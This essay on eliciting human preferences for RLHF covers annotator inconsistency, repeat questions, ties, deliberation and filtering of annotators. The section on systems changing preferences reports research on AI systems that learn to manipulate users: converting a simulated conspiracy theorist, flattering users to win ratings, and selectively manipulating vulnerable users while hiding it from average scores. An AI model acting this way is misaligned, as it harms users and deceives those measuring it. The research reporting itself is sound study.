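The right response to the woman's two answers then depends on the system's job. An assistant helping her think about transplants could point out that she had given opposite answers and ask what had changed. A system that allocated real organs would instead have a duty to follow rules that patients and doctors could inspect and challenge. It is hard to see why the life of patient A or B should depend on whether the developer used her Monday or Friday answer. The proposal's main strength is that it does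 not require every wavering answer to have a correct interpretation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. That means asking people, whose answers about norms can also depend on how the question is worded and the day they are asked. General principles may be steadier than particular judgments, but they leave open how much one should give way to another when they conflict. An institution can at least choose a rule, publish its reasons and apply it to everyone until the rule changes. This makes the system's behaviour predictable, but it doesn't prove that the rule is right.

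### When the system changes the preference it serves

The woman changed her mind without the AI system's influence. If she had discussed the two patients with it on Wednesday, the system might have been part of the reason for her answer on Friday. A system scored on how well it satisfies people can then earn a high score by changing their preferences to match what it provides, as well as by meeting the preferences they already have.

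Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of changing preferences. Reinforcement learning usually scores everything a system does with one fixed reward function. In their model, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

In one of their examples, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Otherwise, he stays as he was or returns to normal. The normal Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100, while the converted Bob scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100.

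Suppose the system runs for three steps and Bob starts out normal. The total for each plan depends on which Bob does the scoring.

| Who scores the three steps | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Converted Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Scoring each step by how Bob feels at the time can reward the system for converting him. Over three steps, he dislikes the first (−100) and enjoys the next two (100 each), for a total of 100, compared with 30 if the system leaves him alone. Over two steps, converting him would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20, so the system would leave him alone. Letting Bob judge at the end is worse, because converting him then scores higher even after one step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on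 clicks resemble the first method, and that standard RLHF can resemble the second because annotators judge a response after reading it.

Using Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule would keep him one, even if he later came to regret it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find that each either rewards influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. One of the cautious targets allows a plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction. Under this target, which is similar to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the system would not influence Bob.

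It would also leave Diana alone. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the numbers can't treat them differently, so someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

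The numbers are invented, and adding them up assumes that a point means the same to Bob before and after his conversion, which philosophers dispute. The example shows that a training target can reward manipulation, but not how often real systems learn to manipulate people.

There is now good evidence that language models can change people's opinions. In experiments published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. In experiments on elections by Hause Lin and colleagues, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points.

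The researchers in both projects had told the models to persuade people, which ordinary assistants are not supposed to do. A study of flattery by Myra Cheng and colleagues, also from 2025, is closer to everyday use. Participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated flattering responses as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the responses that had changed users' views.

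Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested such training on simulated users. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them. They behaved normally with everyone else, so an average satisfaction score would hardly reveal the problem.

### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI puts most weight on what people tell its models to do. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only the instructions that fitted its view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. Its October 2026 announcement of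 an updated Model Spec adds that models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and that instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value.

Instructions have advantages over annotators' clicks. The person giving an instruction usually has a purpose in mind, will see the result and can correct it. Instructions also let a user state a preference about her own preferences, as Alice did. But the same person might give a different instruction on another day. And if instructions are usually, but not always, the clearest signal, the model needs some other idea of what the person values to recognise the exceptions.

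Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives more weight to reflection. It asks Claude to consider a user's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request, and it treats relying on Claude as acceptable when the user would endorse it on reflection. This could protect users from an assistant that merely keeps them coming back. But it also requires Claude to guess what they would endorse, when it is uncertain where their reflection would lead.

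Neither approach removes the problem of influence. Once Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely instruct the system to keep sending him conspiracy theories, and he may well endorse the instruction when he thinks it over.

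## Can elicitation tell settled preferences from improvised answers?

The woman who gave the kidney to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Friday may have been torn, tired or indifferent. Her choices would be the same in all three cases, but a developer should treat each case differently. Asking her in other ways can narrow down the explanation, but doing so has drawbacks.

### Asking again

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, either in a later session or after at least 20 other items, so that people don't simply recall their first answer. They estimate that repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 task.

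Suppose 100 annotators each compare 400 pairs of responses and then see 20 of those pairs again, for a total of 2,000 repeated comparisons. If people change 23% of their answers, as in Jenke and King's surveys, the group's measured rate will usually be within two percentage points of the true rate. Each annotator's measured rate is much less precise, even though 20 repeats meets the minimum that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. Someone whose true rate is 23% could easily change anywhere from 2 to 8 of the 20 answers, for a measured rate of 10% to 40%.

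This is a problem if the developer wants to exclude unreliable annotators. Suppose 10 annotators click at random and the other 90 each have a 23% chance of changing their answer when a question is repeated. If the developer repeats 20 questions and excludes everyone who changes at least 7 answers, they will catch about 9 of the 10 random clickers but also exclude about 14 of the other 90, so most of the people excluded will be ordinary annotators who had bad luck. Repeating 100 questions with the same 35% cut-off nearly eliminates these mistakes, but annotators then have to redo a quarter of their work.

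People waver most on close pairs, so everyone should repeat the same pairs, or at least equally difficult ones. Swapping the positions of the two responses in half of the repeats also helps, because it exposes anyone who always clicks on the left.

Asking someone the same question repeatedly doesn't show why their answers change. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this method doesn't distinguish a missing preference from an improvised one, and that it doesn't detect people who misread the instructions the same way every time.

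### Changing the words

A developer can also write a second version of some items and show each version to half of the annotators. This requires no extra annotations, and the difference between the two averages shows how much the wording affects the group's average answer. Showing both versions to the same people, several days apart, requires more annotations but also shows which people the wording affects. Items repeated with the same wording provide a baseline. If people change 20% of their answers when the wording stays the same and 35% when it changes, the new wording accounts for about 15 percentage points.

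The hard part is writing two versions of a question that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 1,000 pairs would take a skilled writer two to four hours, or 7 to 14 seconds a pair, which is surely too little time. They rightly reject a pair in which one version is about whether a response is accurate and the other is about whether it is accurate and complete. But they treat "harmfulness" and "how dangerous" as equivalent. A racist joke can be harmful without being dangerous, so an annotator who rated it differently on the two questions might still be consistent.

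### Letting people call a tie

An annotator with no preference who has to choose will still cast a vote. If the task allows ties, a reward model can learn from them with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

P(A better) = 1 / (1 + k × exp(−(uA − uB)))

The probability that B is better has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If k is 1, ties are impossible and the formula is the standard one. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, sets k to 5. Two videos with equal scores then tie two-thirds of the time, and each wins one time in six. A tie is therefore evidence that two scores are close. The paper reports that standard reward models often leave sizeable gaps between the scores of tied pairs, while a model trained with this formula keeps them close.

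There is less evidence that ties improve trained models. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarisation, but didn't harm versions of DPO that allow for ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits, but without a dataset in which people had marked the ties.

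Annotators can also say how strong their preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, so it built its reward model from the 291 comparisons in which someone had called one reply "much better". The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people whose data it was not trained on, close to the 73.9% of strong preferences that people themselves repeated after three days. But the test also left out slight preferences, which probably made it easier, so the result doesn't show that discarding them produced a better model.

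A tie can mean that two responses are equally good, that the annotator can't judge them, that she doesn't care, or that each is better in a different way. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding "unsure" or "cannot judge" and not penalising people who use them. A short follow-up question after each tie could also identify people who are torn. Tired annotators can choose "unsure" or "cannot judge" to avoid the effort of deciding, as people do with "don't know" in opinion surveys, so a developer should check whether annotators use these options more towards the end of a session.

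### Easier questions and fewer distracted people

Some instability comes from questions that are too hard or that people answer too fast. Jenke and King suggest timing a small pilot survey and simplifying the questions that take longest. Ghafouri and colleagues would replace a vague criterion such as "high quality" with separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Separate ratings should make answers steadier, but they don't show how people weigh one quality against another.

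Jenke and King also propose screening out people who are too distracted to answer well. At the start of the survey, they ask people how preoccupied they were just beforehand with worries about things like their partner, job, health or money. About a third said they were very or fairly preoccupied. Only 6.2% gave a different answer when asked again at the end, and asking the question had no measurable effect on how steady people's other answers were.

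Researchers more often use trick questions, such as what colour a red pen writes. Jenke and King advise against using these to exclude people. Pass rates ranged from about 30% to nearly 100%, depending on the question, and people's answers were no steadier than their answers to ordinary questions. Earlier research they cite also suggests that people who feel tricked start looking for traps and pay less attention to everything else.

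Screening out preoccupied people has limits too. Even people with nothing on their minds changed 21% of their answers, so screening can't reduce instability much below that. It would also remove more young people than old, since young people are more preoccupied. And it would probably stop working on paid annotators once they learned that they would lose work by admitting to worries. Jenke and King also recommend excluding people who rush through a few practice questions, which may be harder to game.

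If worry or strain affects which responses annotators prefer, and not just how consistently they choose, a developer may never notice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on strained annotators' ratings will pass a test that uses more ratings from the same people. The paper proposes an audit to look for this effect but doesn't establish that it exists.

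Besides distracted respondents, online opt-in polls attract fraudulent ones, who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center study, Mercer (2026) tested three ways to remove them from a survey of 11,114 Americans. No single method worked reliably. Trick questions nearly eliminated the habit of agreeing with everything. They also reduced the effect of answer order, as did an automated screening service, but the service flagged far more people. Matching names to voter records made both problems worse because it removed many real people, including some who had declined to give their names.

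Trick questions may therefore be good at catching people who will agree to anything, but poor at measuring how distracted an honest person is. Removing bad data can also make a result less accurate. *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026), a news report on the test, notes that all three methods made the survey overstate the 2024 Democratic vote slightly more. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which had partly offset the survey's tilt towards the Democrats.

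### Helping people make up their minds

If people improvise answers because they have never thought about a question, a developer could give them a chance to think about it first. The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling for this purpose. A random sample of people read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. They answer the same questionnaire before and after, and they don't have to reach a consensus.

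In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend of this kind. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. A control group who answered the questions but didn't attend changed much less. A year later, attendees still voted differently from the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement, so the voting difference is weaker evidence that the opinions people formed that weekend lasted.

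An earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, shows more directly how deliberation could help identify settled views. Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues had half of the participants first discuss a plan to expand the local airport, and the other half a plan for towns to share tax revenue, so they could compare people who had discussed a subject with people who hadn't yet. Discussion barely changed opinions about the airport, a well-known local controversy, but it changed opinions about sharing revenue much more. An opinion that stays the same after a weekend of good counterarguments was probably settled beforehand. But group averages can hide individual changes in opposite directions, so a developer would have to compare each person's answers before and after discussion.

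A weekend with travel, hotels and experts is far too expensive for routine annotation. Asking people for their reasons costs little, but it can make their choices worse. In a 1993 experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first had to explain what they liked and disliked about the posters tended to choose different ones from the other students, and were less satisfied with their choice when phoned a few weeks later. Perhaps, as in Wilson's experiments on attitudes, they had relied on reasons that were easy to state instead of on their feelings.

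Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a more structured method in 2024, called a moral graph. A chatbot shows participants a difficult message, such as a request for advice about an abortion, and asks what an AI system should pay attention to when it replies. It summarises each person's answer on a card, which the person can correct. Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from one card's value to another's, and say whether that person became wiser. Each "yes" adds an arrow from the old value to the new one. The method treats values as the wisest for that situation if the most arrows lead to them, directly or through other values.

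The method asks people how to weigh values against each other in a particular case, which general statements about honesty or kindness don't settle. Klingefjord and colleagues tried it on 500 Americans with three divisive messages, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if other participants didn't vote their value the wisest. But people can find a process fair and still give different answers a week later. The stories may also encourage agreement, since they present a change of values and ask whether it was an improvement. Developers could check this by reversing the story for half of the participants. If most people in one group say that moving from A to B made someone wiser, and most in the other group say the same about moving from B to A, the graph's arrows mainly reflect a tendency to agree.

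### Measuring a preference or producing one

Deliberative Polling and the moral graph probably both create some of the preferences they record. Whether this is a fault depends on the developer's purpose. A developer trying to predict how users will rate a chatbot tomorrow should avoid these methods, because most users will not have spent a weekend discussing the subject. But a developer writing rules for how a chatbot should discuss abortion has good reason to prefer considered views, even if people formed them during the process.

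That defence is weaker if the view depends on who ran the process. A developer could hold two weekends with different moderators, experts and briefing materials, and randomly assign people to one or the other. If both groups reached much the same view, the developer could reasonably say that people tend to arrive at it when they think the subject through. If the groups ended up far apart, each result would partly reflect the organisers' choices, and the developer should not describe either as what the public wants.

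The organisers shouldn't gain from a particular result either. An assistant that interviews users about how they want it to behave could lead them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, as the other system did with Bob.

### When the interviewer is an AI

AI interviewers could make it affordable to ask thousands of people follow-up questions. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Sepulvado (2026) ran an experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked for more detail and sorted the answers into categories during the survey. People gave more detailed and informative answers but enjoyed the survey slightly less. The chatbots also assigned some categories wrongly because respondents tended to agree with the chatbots. The moral graph could have the same problem, since it relies on people to correct a chatbot's summary of their values.

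Speaking instead of typing also changes what people tell an AI. Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, compared 252 interviews and found that spoken answers had more than three times as many words as typed ones but only 28% more themes. People seem to have used most of the extra words to elaborate on the same points. 55% of participants would rather have typed, for comfort and privacy.

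People may be franker when no human is listening. *Qui pose la question ?* (Guillaud, 2026) describes a British survey of working life in which 14% of people interviewed face to face in 2024 were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% of those who answered online. Some of that gap may come from who agreed to answer online. When Nesta, a British innovation agency, tried AI interviewers, some participants found them less judgmental than a person, while people who were sceptical of AI kept their answers short. In earlier trials, some participants had asked ChatGPT for the "right" answers. An AI interviewer may be a poor way to find out how people want AI to behave, because the people with the most doubts about AI would tell it the least.

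How frankly people answer also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports that job candidates behave differently with an AI interviewer, which can't detect when they exaggerate. A user describing how she wants her own assistant to behave has less reason to exaggerate, but an annotator who hopes for more work may say what she thinks the developer wants to hear.

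### People who are torn

Excluding people who give unstable answers can remove those who find a question hard because they see both sides. Suppose 100 people compare two replies about assisted dying. Reply A emphasises a patient's freedom to choose, and reply B emphasises the protection of vulnerable people. Forty people always choose A, 20 always choose B, and the other 40 are torn and choose each reply half the time. A gets 60% of the votes. If the developer drops everyone who wavers, A gets 67%, and the gap between the replies' scores rises from about 0.4 to 0.7, so the model learns a stronger preference for A.

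A developer can instead keep these people and record them as uncertain. Counting each as half a vote for A and half for B gives A 60% again, but the developer now also knows that 40 people are uncertain. If they are torn, the developer could try a third reply that takes both concerns seriously. There is less reason to write one if they don't care. Repeated choices can't distinguish these cases, because torn and indifferent people both split their votes evenly. It is therefore worth asking people who waver whether the choice was difficult or unimportant.

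Whether a developer may exclude annotators also depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the developer's own judgment, those who provide evidence about some question, and those who have authority to decide how a model behaves. A developer who has written a detailed rule can reasonably drop people who apply it erratically. If annotators provide evidence, it makes sense to give less weight to those whose answers carry little information. But if they represent the public, dropping people who are torn is more like throwing out their ballots. When people must be screened out, Jenke and King recommend either stating that the results apply only to those who remain or recruiting more people from the groups most likely to be excluded.

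### Does filtering improve the model?

Developers might accept some unfairness if filtering clearly produced better models, but the evidence so far is indirect. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting each annotator's answers by the annotator's consistency, and say it is an open question whether this would improve a reward model. Nobody seems to have published a direct test since.

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing this, with a method that weights comparisons by annotators' reliability. They tried it on two language models and two datasets, with three kinds of training. It raised 32 of 36 scores on automated benchmarks, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. But they measured reliability by how well an annotator's answers fit the pattern of everyone's answers, and didn't check whether annotators would give the same answers again.

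Some of the largest gains also came from a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as a person, though different people may have supplied the ratings in one position. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from discarding disputed comparisons rather than finding reliable people. In another test, when they weighted comparisons by agreement but left out the step that estimates the true answers, the model scored slightly worse than ordinary DPO on two of three measures.

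Other developers filter comparisons by whether they match models' judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used a reward model trained on human-checked labels, along with other AI judges, to select about 5 million further comparisons. This could remove many careless labels, but it could also remove sincere judgments that the models did not predict and keep errors that the models share with annotators, such as a preference for longer responses.

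A developer could run a fairly simple, direct test by repeating enough comparisons to measure each annotator's consistency. They could then train one model on answers weighted by consistency, another on unweighted answers, and a third after removing the same amount of data at random. New judges would compare the three models' responses without knowing which model wrote each one. Some of these judges should be people who waver, because a model trained mainly on consistent annotators may do well only with judges who are also consistent.
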